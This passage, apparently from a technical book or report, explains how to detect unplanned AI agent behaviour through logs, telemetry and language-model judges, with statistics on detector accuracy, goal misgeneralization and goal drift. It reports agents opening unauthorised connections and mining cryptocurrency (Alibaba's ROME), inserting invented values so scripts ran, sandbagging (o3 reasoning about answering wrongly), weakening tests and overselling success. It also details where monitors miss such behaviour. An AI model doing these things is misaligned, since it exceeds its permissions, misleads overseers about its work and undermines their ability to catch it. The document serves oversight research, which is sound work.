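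One of their examples concerns a virtual machine, a simulated computer that a customer rents. The machine regularly sends a signal to the physical computer it runs on, and the monitor treats that signal as proof that the machine is working. But the signal doesn't travel over the network the customer uses, so if that connection breaks, the monitor still reports the machine as healthy even though the customer can't reach it.

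In another example, a storage server was running out of space, but a bug hid this from the program that assigned work to the servers. The program therefore kept sending data to the server, which repeatedly crashed and restarted. The system eventually removed the server, which put more load on the others, and more of them ran short of space and failed in the same way. Each automatic response was reasonable given the information available, but together they spread the fault.

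The gap can be large even when every measurement is correct. Suppose each server has a 0.1% chance of being slow at any moment, independently of the others. A dashboard shows that 99.9% of servers are healthy. If a customer's request has to wait for answers from 100 servers, the chance that at least one of them is slow is

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 9.5\%$$

so nearly one request in ten is slow.

Rerouted traffic and self-repair hide most of a fault's effect from users too. But in a gray failure users notice the fault, and operators may first hear about it from them. Huang and colleagues recommend also monitoring systems from the applications' side and combining observations from many machines.

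## Finding unplanned behaviour in logs and telemetry

Huang and colleagues' advice to combine observations from different places also applies to agents. One source is the trace, or transcript, which records a run step by step, including what the agent read, the commands it issued, the results and any reasoning it wrote down. Another is telemetry, which is what the surrounding infrastructure measures, such as network traffic and processor use.

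### The firewall alerts at Alibaba

A team affiliated with Alibaba needed both kinds of record to work out what its agent, ROME, was doing. The team had trained ROME, a language model, to use tools and run code, using more than a million recorded runs. Each run took place in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have restricted its network access. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the first signal came from security telemetry, "not from training curves". Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and others looked like cryptocurrency mining.

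The researchers at first took the firewall violations for an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its system measurements and training traces. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs of those episodes contained the commands that led to it. In one case, the agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine. It had also used the team's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. The task instructions had not asked for either action, and the agent did not need them to complete its tasks.

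This is good evidence that the agent's commands caused the traffic, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning caused the agent to issue those commands. The team calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" normally means useful for achieving something else, but the team says the tasks did not require these actions, so it isn't clear why a reward for finishing tasks would favour them. The model could have picked up the habit from earlier training on code, or reacted to something in a task's files. The team could have tested this by giving the same tasks to versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning and comparing how often each made such connections, but the account of the incident includes no such comparison.

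The team searched the logs of its whole dataset and sorted the problems into safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness, but did not say how many incidents it found or how many runs fell into each group. Without those counts, readers cannot tell whether the problems were rare or common. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. Its headline implies that the agent meant to escape and to hide what it was doing, which the team's evidence does not establish.

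### Recording runs and matching the times

Investigators can only examine records that somebody kept. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping everything the agent received before it started, every step it took, its final answer and the details of how the grader scored it. To tell whether an agent cheated, investigators need its full instructions, because an action allowed in one task may be forbidden in another. These instructions are often split among the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw.

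A timestamp alone may not identify the episode behind a firewall alert. The software that managed ROME's sandboxes can run tens of thousands at once, so a single alert could coincide with many episodes. Investigators also need to know which machine sent the traffic and whether the clocks on the firewall and the training servers agree.

Even a perfect match in time can be a coincidence. Suppose ten separate alerts all arrive while an agent is running code on the affected machine. The probability of this happening by chance is one in ten billion if agents run code there 10% of the time, but 35% if they run it 90% of the time. The Alibaba team does not report how often agents ran code, so the commands in the logs are stronger evidence than the timing.

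### Searching with rules, groups and language models

At Alibaba, the team knew where to look because of the alerts. Without such a lead, someone has to search all the runs, and there is usually too much to read. One transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. Reading a few at random takes less time, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that such spot checks may miss infrequent behaviour such as cheating.

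The cheapest way to search all the logs is with rules that count events or look for fixed phrases, such as "permission denied". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) analysed 6,390 attempts by agents based on nine models at 71 hacking exercises. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn. One agent refused to comply in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's filter for policy violations in 30%. Someone who saw only the pass rates could have mistaken these failures for a lack of skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes these results as preliminary.

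Searching logs for fixed phrases works badly when agents can express the same thing in many ways. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, searched for refusals using "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few, but models worded their refusals differently, and some clear refusals contained no obvious keyword.

Clustering groups similar runs without anyone having to name the behaviour in advance. For example, a small group of runs with heavy processor use and little output would be worth reading, and might turn out to be cryptocurrency mining. Transluce's *Analysis Overview* explains that its tool, Docent, can identify common failures and group the traces that contain each one. But runs in a cluster are similar only in some measured respect, so a person still has to read them to find out what behaviour they share. A strategy that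 leaves only small signs in otherwise ordinary runs may not form a cluster.

The most flexible method is to have a language model read each transcript and judge it against a rubric, a written definition of the behaviour. Dubois and colleagues warn that the model sometimes starts doing the agent's task instead of judging it, or reports something that is not in the transcript. Asking it to cite the exact lines behind each verdict reduces false reports and makes the verdict easier to check. *Inspect Scout*, a free tool that Meridian Labs built with AISI, runs both fixed rules and language models over transcripts and can compare their results with human labels. AISI has also released Transect, which helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

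### What large-scale reading has found

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used Docent with GPT-5 to analyse 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks.

The CORE-Bench benchmark asks agents to reproduce published results by running the original code. When DeepSeek V3 could not get a script to run, it edited the file to insert invented values. Agents handling customer service for a simulated airline booked flights with the wrong payment card. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents came across the benchmark's own answers online in eight cases. In at least two of these, the agent carried on without using the answer, so a rule that flagged every visit to such a page would have overcounted cheating.

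The Docent search also exposed a fault in TAU-bench, the source of the airline tasks. The benchmark comes with an agent that receives worked examples before it starts, and some of these examples were taken from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with that agent, and they excluded all those runs from their own benchmark results.

Kirgis and colleagues later found more faults in the same airline test. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable models did worse. Language models then judged whether each answer deserved to pass, without seeing its grade, and people checked every question. Half of the 50 tasks were faulty: nine conflicted with the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. An agent's score was the proportion of tasks it would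 complete in five attempts out of five. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%, so their average on the faulty tasks had been only 1.6%. Starting from failures works well for finding faults that hide an agent's ability, but it could miss tasks that let a wrong answer pass.

They also used the transcripts to compare models with roughly equal scores on the benchmark. On 13 tasks, the simulated customer had instructions to press for something the policy forbade, and GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

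### Checking the readers by hand

A language model's verdict, like any other measurement, can be wrong. Kirgis and colleagues accept that using models to judge models brings back some of the problems of the original test, but they argue that looking for one behaviour in a transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but the judging model's accuracy depends on the behaviour it is looking for, so people have to check it each time.

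Kapoor and colleagues had people check samples of Docent's flags for three rubrics. The flags were correct in 87% of 49 transcripts on AssistantBench, all 31 on CORE-Bench and 94% of 36 on TAU-bench. These results are good, but the samples are small. A tool whose flags were right 91% of the time would still get 31 out of 31 about once in twenty tries. Two of the rubrics covered following instructions and the third covered whether agents checked their work, so none was about cheating. The researchers checked only transcripts that Docent had flagged, because confirming that a long transcript contains no violation takes much more work, so the results do not show how many cases Docent missed.

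On one rubric, GPT-5's verdicts agreed well with Claude Sonnet 4's (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Agreement makes random error less likely, but both models can make the same mistake.

Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 for their refusal reader on 400 samples. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and only one researcher labelled the samples. The team also changed its definition of an indirect refusal after seeing the validation results, so a fresh set of transcripts would be a fairer test of the final version. They advise keeping the reader's classifications hidden from the people who label transcripts, and including transcripts that the reader did not flag.

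METR tested detectors on subtler behaviour. *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes its collection of 10,919 transcripts from 21 models working on software and research tasks. The best detectors caught 80% to 90% of runs with reward hacking or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), while wrongly flagging 5% of normal runs.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate can mislead when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 0.5% of runs contain a forbidden shortcut, and a detector catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 20,000 runs, 100 contain the shortcut, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 199 of the 19,900 normal runs, so only 95 of its 294 flags, or about 32%, are correct.

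In general, if $p$ is the share of runs with the behaviour, $s$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of normal runs it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

The table applies this formula to the detector in the example and to one that catches 85% of cases with 5% false alarms, which is typical of METR's best results.

| Runs with the behaviour | Correct flags (95% caught, 1% false alarms) | Correct flags (85% caught, 5% false alarms) |
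|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 47% |
| 2% | 66% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 32% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% |

When the behaviour is rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags more than catching the last few cases does. In the example, halving the false alarms would raise that share from 32% to 49%, while catching every case would raise it only to 33%.

A detector whose flags are mostly wrong can still be useful, because someone can read the 294 transcripts it flags but not all 20,000. Adding a different kind of evidence helps even more. Suppose a firewall has the same error rates as the detector, and its errors are independent of the detector's. The runs flagged by both would include about 90 with the shortcut and only two without it, so about 98% would be real cases. Two language models reading the same transcript would probably not do as well, because the same things may mislead both.

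### From flags to a rate

The detector in the example flags 1.47% of runs, almost three times the true rate of 0.5%. If $r$ is the share of runs flagged, the corrected estimate is

$$p = \frac{r - f}{s - f}$$

which gives (0.0147 − 0.01) / 0.94 = 0.005, as it should. But the correction depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If that rate were really 1.2%, the same number of flags would imply that only 0.29% of runs contained the shortcut. A team that had measured its false alarms on a few hundred transcripts could not tell these rates apart.

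Missed cases are harder to measure. Suppose someone reads 300 of the 19,706 runs that the detector did not flag and finds no shortcut. If 0.5% of the unflagged runs contained one, there would still be a 22% chance of this result. That rate would mean about 99 missed cases, more than the 95 the detector found. Dubois and colleagues suggest first running a broader search, such as one for any use of the internet, and then reading the runs it finds by hand to look for cheating. This finds more cases for the same effort, but still misses any that the broader search does not find.

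How much these errors matter depends on the purpose of the search. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of searching for agents that delete databases. False alarms are easy to dismiss by reading the transcript, so the search should mainly avoid missing real cases. Someone who wants to know whether a behaviour makes agents more successful has to control both kinds of error, since either can bias the comparison.

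Rogero's figure of nearly 2% for severe cases in real coding sessions comes from Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which used language models to judge about 8,600 transcripts. The figure applies only to SWE-chat, a public collection, where the rates were 1.9% for weakened checks and 1.8% for oversold success. In Transluce's own transcripts, the corresponding rates were 0.0% and 0.1%.

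The judge's false-alarm rate for weakened checks must have been well below 1% on Transluce's 3,671 transcripts. At 1%, it would have flagged about 37 of them even if no agent had done anything wrong, but a reported rate that rounds to 0.0% means it flagged one at most. The judge may have been less accurate on SWE-chat, where the users and tasks differed. Because the rates differ between the two collections, neither applies to coding agents in general.

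### How long detection takes

All these accuracy figures come from finished transcripts, so they don't show how soon a detector would have raised an alarm. Dubois and colleagues list as an open question how early in a transcript a reader can reliably detect a warning sign. The ROME team does not say how long the agent had been making unauthorised connections before the first alert, or how long the team then took to find the cause. OpenAI took three months to discover that its agent had used somebody else's test tokens.

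Reading only a sample adds to the delay. If a team runs 1,000 episodes a day and reads 20 of them, it will take ten days on average to find a behaviour that occurs in 0.5% of episodes. By then, the behaviour will have occurred about 50 times. A firewall can raise an alert during the run if the behaviour breaks one of its rules.

### Unknown behaviours and unreliable records

Rubrics and hand-labelled examples cover only behaviours that somebody has already thought of. Nobody can measure how often a detector misses other strategies, because there are no labelled examples to test it on. Dubois and colleagues suggest giving language models that read logs an "other" category, which sometimes turns up something new. Rules that detect effects, rather than specific behaviours, may also help. Alibaba's firewall could detect an agent mining cryptocurrency without a description of that behaviour, because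 it monitored for forbidden traffic from any source.

Records can also be incomplete or altered. METR and Redwood Research found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. Telemetry collected outside the sandbox is harder for an agent to change, but contains much less detail about what the agent was doing.

The agent's written reasoning is often the most informative part of a trace. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well. In another, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score would be the same as if it had never considered it. METR's researchers found that their detectors needed the written reasoning to detect sandbagging well, but that it made little difference for reward hacking. They suspect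 this is because sandbagging often leaves no sign in the output, whereas a rigged test is visible in the code.

Sandbagging detectors that rely on a model's reasoning depend on evidence that may be wrong. The reasoning is text the model has produced, and it can omit what caused an action or give a reason that had no influence. For example, an agent might write that a test is outdated and then delete it. It may have deleted the test for that reason, or it may have learned to delete failing tests and write a plausible reason first. The trace would look the same in both cases, so reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

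To help separate these explanations, researchers could restart the run from just before the deletion, replace the sentence about the outdated test with one saying that the test is correct, and repeat this many times to see how often the agent still deletes the test. If it does so as often as with the original sentence, the stated reason probably had little influence. Kapoor and colleagues describe a similar procedure for finding out whether a particular error caused an agent to fail, in which they would save the state of the agent and its environment at the error, correct the error and let the run continue. This required more computation than they could manage, so they could report which errors were correlated with failure but not which ones caused it.

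## Telling a better solution from a drifted objective

Even a complete log records only what a system did, and several different goals may lead to the same actions. Those actions also receive the same reward whichever goal is behind them, which is why the household robot could learn to head for the window instead of the sink.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same moves. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the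 level.

The training levels had varied a great deal, but the coin had always been in the same place. When the researchers placed it randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

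Varying the training environment does not always work so quickly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it went to that corner even after they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear in increasingly large regions around the corner during training, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

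*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without any reward information there, and reports that it generalised to the coin. An agent can learn from levels without rewards that the coin and the right-hand end are separate, but not which of them earned the reward. The learning algorithm must therefore have its own rule for choosing between them, and that rule could be wrong in another game.

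### How much one test can tell

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence from a test. To compare two possible goals, multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{go right})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{get the coin})}$$

Suppose someone starts by thinking the two goals are equally likely. Under either goal, we would expect the agent to run to the right-hand end of a training level and collect the coin, so seeing it do this gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The standard agent in the 2023 study trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, and its behaviour across all of that training would leave the odds even.

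With the coin moved to the middle, an agent that goes right may still touch it by accident, and one that goes for the coin may miss it. Suppose the probability of finishing without the coin is 0.9 under "go right" and 0.1 under "get the coin". Starting from even odds, if the agent finishes without the coin, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of "go right". Three independent tests with the same result make them 9 × 9 × 9, or 729, to 1.

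If all three levels put the coin on the same kind of ledge and the agent has never learned to climb one, the tests are not independent and may count for little more than a single test. The starting odds also matter, since someone who began at 100 to 1 in favour of "get the coin" would end up at only about 7 to 1 in favour of "go right".

A ratio of 729 to 1 is also no evidence about goals left out of the comparison. Langosco and colleagues considered whether their agent was heading for the tall wall at the end of the level. With the coin in the middle, this goal predicts the same behaviour as "go right", so no number of such tests could distinguish the two. They therefore made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which fits "go right" much better.

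A system might also fail a test because it is incompetent, without pursuing any goal. To separate these cases, Langosco and colleagues compare how well the system's path fits an agent pursuing some reward with how well it fits a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid world, this measure gave a policy that went to the goal's old location a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, the same as one that went to the right place, while a policy that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

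### Definitions that need a true reward

Langosco and colleagues could say that their agent had the wrong goal because they had chosen the intended goal themselves. The formal definitions of reward hacking also take the intended goal as given. They compare a "proxy" reward, which is the specified objective, with a "true" reward, which represents the intended one.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Formally, there must be two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

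$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where $J$ is the total reward a policy earns on average.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because it never ranks a plan above one that is better for the owner.

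That proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, averaging 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, it gets 1 on both, so the proxy goes up and the true reward goes down. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every policy is allowed, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

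This definition makes almost any proxy hackable and gives no test for whether a particular system has hacked it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds a threshold, the true reward earned by a base policy such as a model of ordinary human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

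The motorway simulation, in which cars block the slip road to keep the average speed up, fits this definition. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. Optimising speed lowered the true reward from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38 (in thousands), because the waiting cars' journeys became extremely long.

Strangely, under this threshold, whether a behaviour counts as reward hacking can depend on the base policy. A household robot might hide a few toys under the sofa but put away more than its predecessor did. If the predecessor is the base policy and the owner is better off overall, hiding the toys does not count as reward hacking. If the predecessor had been better, the same behaviour might count.

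Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower limit on how much the true reward must improve:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Each $\Delta$ is the gain over the base policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The correlation between the two rewards is $r$, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the new policy's situations and actions differ from the base policy's. If $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by 1, the true reward must have improved by at least 0.5 when $\chi^2$ is 1. When $\chi^2$ is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

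This is useful because people can estimate $r$ by judging only ordinary behaviour. When the researchers penalised $\chi^2$ during training, the traffic policy's true reward was −1.15, better than the base policy's. But the guarantee is weakest for the strategies that are hardest to judge, because a strategy unlike anything the base policy does makes $\chi^2$ large. Move 37 was unusual in this way.

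Both definitions need a true reward, and outside an experiment nobody may be able to write one. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward. They did not train a policy on it directly, because they had found that a policy optimised enough against it could hack it too.

Researchers can disagree about which reward is the true one. In the simulated insulin task, Pan and colleagues treated the patient's health risk as the proxy and the cost of treatment as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used the cost of insulin as the proxy and the patient's health as the true reward. A policy that saves money by letting the patient's health decline would therefore be reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, but progress by Pan and colleagues'.

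A language model can substitute for the missing reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses one to score each response from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, with instructions to judge what the response does rather than the claims in its comments. Someone must still describe the task to the judge, including what counts as a genuine solution. If training then rewards low scores, the judge's score becomes another proxy for the intended objective.

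### When designers change their minds

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind argued in 2020 that the designer's intent separates ingenuity from gaming. Dharna and colleagues, including Krakovna, similarly trace exploits to the gap between what designers want and what they ask for. On this view, the same action can be good in one setting and gaming in another, as with the agents that looked up existing fixes for bugs.

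Intent is harder to use as a test when designers change their minds after seeing the result. Loon's staff overrode the first zigzag route, but a later one set a record. If they intended a straight route, zigzagging was a fault until they saw where it led. It makes more sense to say they wanted a fast flight all along and were mistaken about how to get one. To tell a better solution from a drifted objective, intent has to mean the outcome people want, taking its drawbacks into account, rather than the method they expect.

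The physicists working on the tokamak changed their minds in the other direction. They had not told the controller's designers to protect the coils, but they surely would have if asked. Their objection made explicit a requirement they already had.

Sometimes a team changes its aim after seeing the result. The simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips failed to walk, and it would still have failed if its designers had decided to sell the motion for inspecting pipes. A team whose metric has just improved has a reason to decide that it likes the new behaviour. Writing down beforehand which outcomes would count as failure makes it harder to change the aim without noticing.

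People can honestly judge a result to be welcome and still not know what the system will do next. The CoinRun agent, for example, did what its designers wanted in every training level it completed.

### What different tests can settle

| Test | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the conditions | Which of the goals under comparison predicts behaviour better | Goals that the new conditions do not separate |
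| Measure outcomes left out of training | Whether a high score has a particular cost | Costs nobody thought to measure |
| Remove the scoring loophole | How much of the score depended on it | Whether there are other loopholes |
| Inspect the network's internals | What information it holds and, after edits, what affects its actions | Whether the same parts matter in new situations |
| Ask informed users | Whether they accept the result and its known costs | How the system behaves elsewhere |

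New conditions can be made up of familiar objects in different proportions. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent collected keys to open chests and received reward only for opening the chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. The test had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

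Some changes to the environment reveal a preference that nobody had judged right or wrong. One agent was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more to its choice than shape. The training reward did not specify which feature should matter, so only the designer could say whether this was a mistake.

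Someone who only has to decide whether to use a system may learn more from its results than from theories about its goal. The fault in the traffic policy shows up immediately in the waiting driver's journey time. The results have to cover a long enough period, though. Laidlaw and colleagues show an insulin policy whose doses are almost the same as the base policy's, but slightly lower on average. Comparing individual doses would reveal little wrong, even though the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

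Researchers can remove a loophole by blocking it for the trained system or by training a new system without it. If blocking it makes the trained system's score collapse, most of the score came from the loophole. Retraining shows whether a better solution can be found, as one was for the tokamak, but it may also produce a new exploit. The hide-and-seek hiders still learned to push the seekers away after the researchers extended the penalty meant to prevent it. *ImpossibleBench* instead removed the honest solution, so a system could pass only by breaking the instructions.

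Inspecting a network can mislead researchers when the part they examine doesn't choose the actions. The CoinRun agent had a policy, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and guided the policy's training. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic's estimates on 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the policy kept moving the agent through it. Anyone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall. Editing the network and watching its behaviour, as researchers did with the Sokoban plans, would test such a conclusion.

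Users can judge only what they know about, and the people harmed, such as the driver stuck on the slip road, may not be users. Asking for approval is therefore most useful after somebody has measured the results and found out whom they affect.

### Goals that slip during a long run

To find drift, researchers have to give an agent a goal and see whether its behaviour moves away from that goal during the run. The CoinRun agent did not drift in this sense, because its training had finished and it went right in the changed levels just as it had in the old ones.

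Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Each agent's standing instructions (the system prompt) gave it a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies it invested in. The agent then received news articles and emails favouring the opposite goal, profit, but none ordered it to change. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, then switch back.

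Their main drift score compares the share of money the agent puts toward its assigned goal with the share in an undisturbed run. If the agent would normally put 80% into low-emission companies but puts only 60% there under pressure, the score is 0.2. They also measured whether the agent failed to sell the stocks it no longer needed after a switch.

All four models drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only goal reduced drift considerably. The agents had more trouble switching back to their original goal after pursuing another one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to its goal after 64 steps, or more than 90,000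 tokens. In general, the agents were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

#### Has the goal changed?

Arike and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal states, but they asked the agents to state their goals at the end of one set of runs. Agents with higher drift scores more often stated the wrong goal, which makes careless trading a less likely explanation. But the same long record of buying for profit could have influenced both the trades and the answers, so the answers are not independent evidence of a changed goal.

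The researchers tested two explanations of how the record has this effect. Filler text usually caused much less drift than an equally long period of seeking profit, so the drift doesn't seem to come mainly from the length of text pushing the original goal too far back. They then filled the record with meaningless replies from the agent. Agents drifted more when there were more of these replies, which suggests that models tend to repeat the pattern of their earlier responses. Most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

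If the explanation is right, an agent can buy profitable stocks because its record is full of such purchases, without having adopted profit as a goal. It would behave like an agent that had adopted that goal until the usual purchases stopped being profitable. A test could therefore make those purchases unprofitable and check whether the agent buys something else, as one pursuing profit should.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps under the same kind of pressure. The models then took over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run in which it had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept consistently to the assigned goal. In the hardest version, which also included a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1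 consistently recovered in full within ten steps.

These comparisons are useful because a model's weights are the same whether it starts a run or takes one over, so any difference in behaviour must come from the text it has been given. A model that resists pressure in a fresh run may therefore still be unreliable when it takes over another agent's work, which is common in multi-agent systems.

Menon and colleagues measured drift by

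$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{\text{money in the right stocks} - \text{money in the wrong stocks}}{\text{total budget}}\right)$$

An agent with all its money in the right stocks scores 0, and one with all of it in the wrong stocks scores 1. An agent that held only cash would score 0.5, even though it had done nothing to pursue the rival goal. In the hardest test, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones. The researchers count this failure to sell as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget.

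Some of the apparent drift, at least for GPT-5-mini, was a reasonable misunderstanding of an unclear prompt. An earlier wording did not say whether the budget included stocks the agent already held. When the researchers clarified this, GPT-5-mini went from imperfect to consistently perfect adherence, while most other models improved slightly or not at all.

A test of whether models follow the system prompt when a user's message contradicts it did not predict drift well either. Qwen3-235B was among the better models on this test but drifted in several of the other experiments. A smaller set of runs in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect of inheriting a record depends strongly on the setting.

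#### Other causes that look like drift

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) studies drift in more realistic programming tasks, where agents have to respect a constraint from the system prompt. It finds that agents resist drift much better under some conflicts than others, and it names value alignment, adversarial pressure and accumulated context as likely factors. If an agent abandons a constraint that conflicts with values from its training, it may be returning to an old preference instead of developing a new one.

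An agent may also break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. Long runs often exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so the surrounding software compresses the earlier part. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) warns that this compression can silently erase material. A quick test is to put the missing rule back. If the agent then returns to normal behaviour, that suggests the missing text was the cause.

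*The Horizon Gap* also distinguishes drift from a loss of competence. It describes a benchmark in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. The meltdowns were not clearly linked to how full the context was. An agent in such a loop is no longer pursuing its goal effectively, but that does not mean it is pursuing a different goal.

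Step-by-step checks can miss drift because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, it develops gradually through actions that each seem plausible. A monitor that checks only whether each step follows from the last could approve every step of a run that ends up far from its task. The monitor also has to compare each step with the original instructions.

### The same hack under different instructions

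In the drift experiments, the text an agent reads changes its behaviour during a run. Instructions can also change what a model learns from training, even if its behaviour during training stays the same. Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to reward hack became more likely to misbehave in other kinds of task, but that this spread much less when the training instructions presented the hacking as permitted.

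Rewarding a model for a hack it had no permission to use may strengthen both a habit of exploiting this kind of test and a habit of disregarding what people want. When the instructions allow the hack, the model can exploit the test and still be doing what people asked, so the reward may strengthen the second habit less. The rewards and the code could be identical in both cases, so neither would show which habit the model had learned.

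*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists five framings that make such comparisons possible. The most permissive asks the model to hack in order to help researchers find weak tests, and calls this aligned behaviour. A second says that passing the grading script is the only goal. A third, neutral framing only describes the hacks. The fourth forbids them, and the fifth also forbids them but adds that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use them.

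Giving a model permission during training may leave a problem that ordinary tests miss. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misalignment, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model might behave well in most conversations but badly in those that resemble its training. If so, the Anthropic result overstates how much permission helps. Researchers can check by testing the model with prompts like those it trained on, as well as ordinary ones.

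### Eleven hours or 270

How evaluators treat a suspicious success can affect a measurement more than anything else. METR (2026) estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

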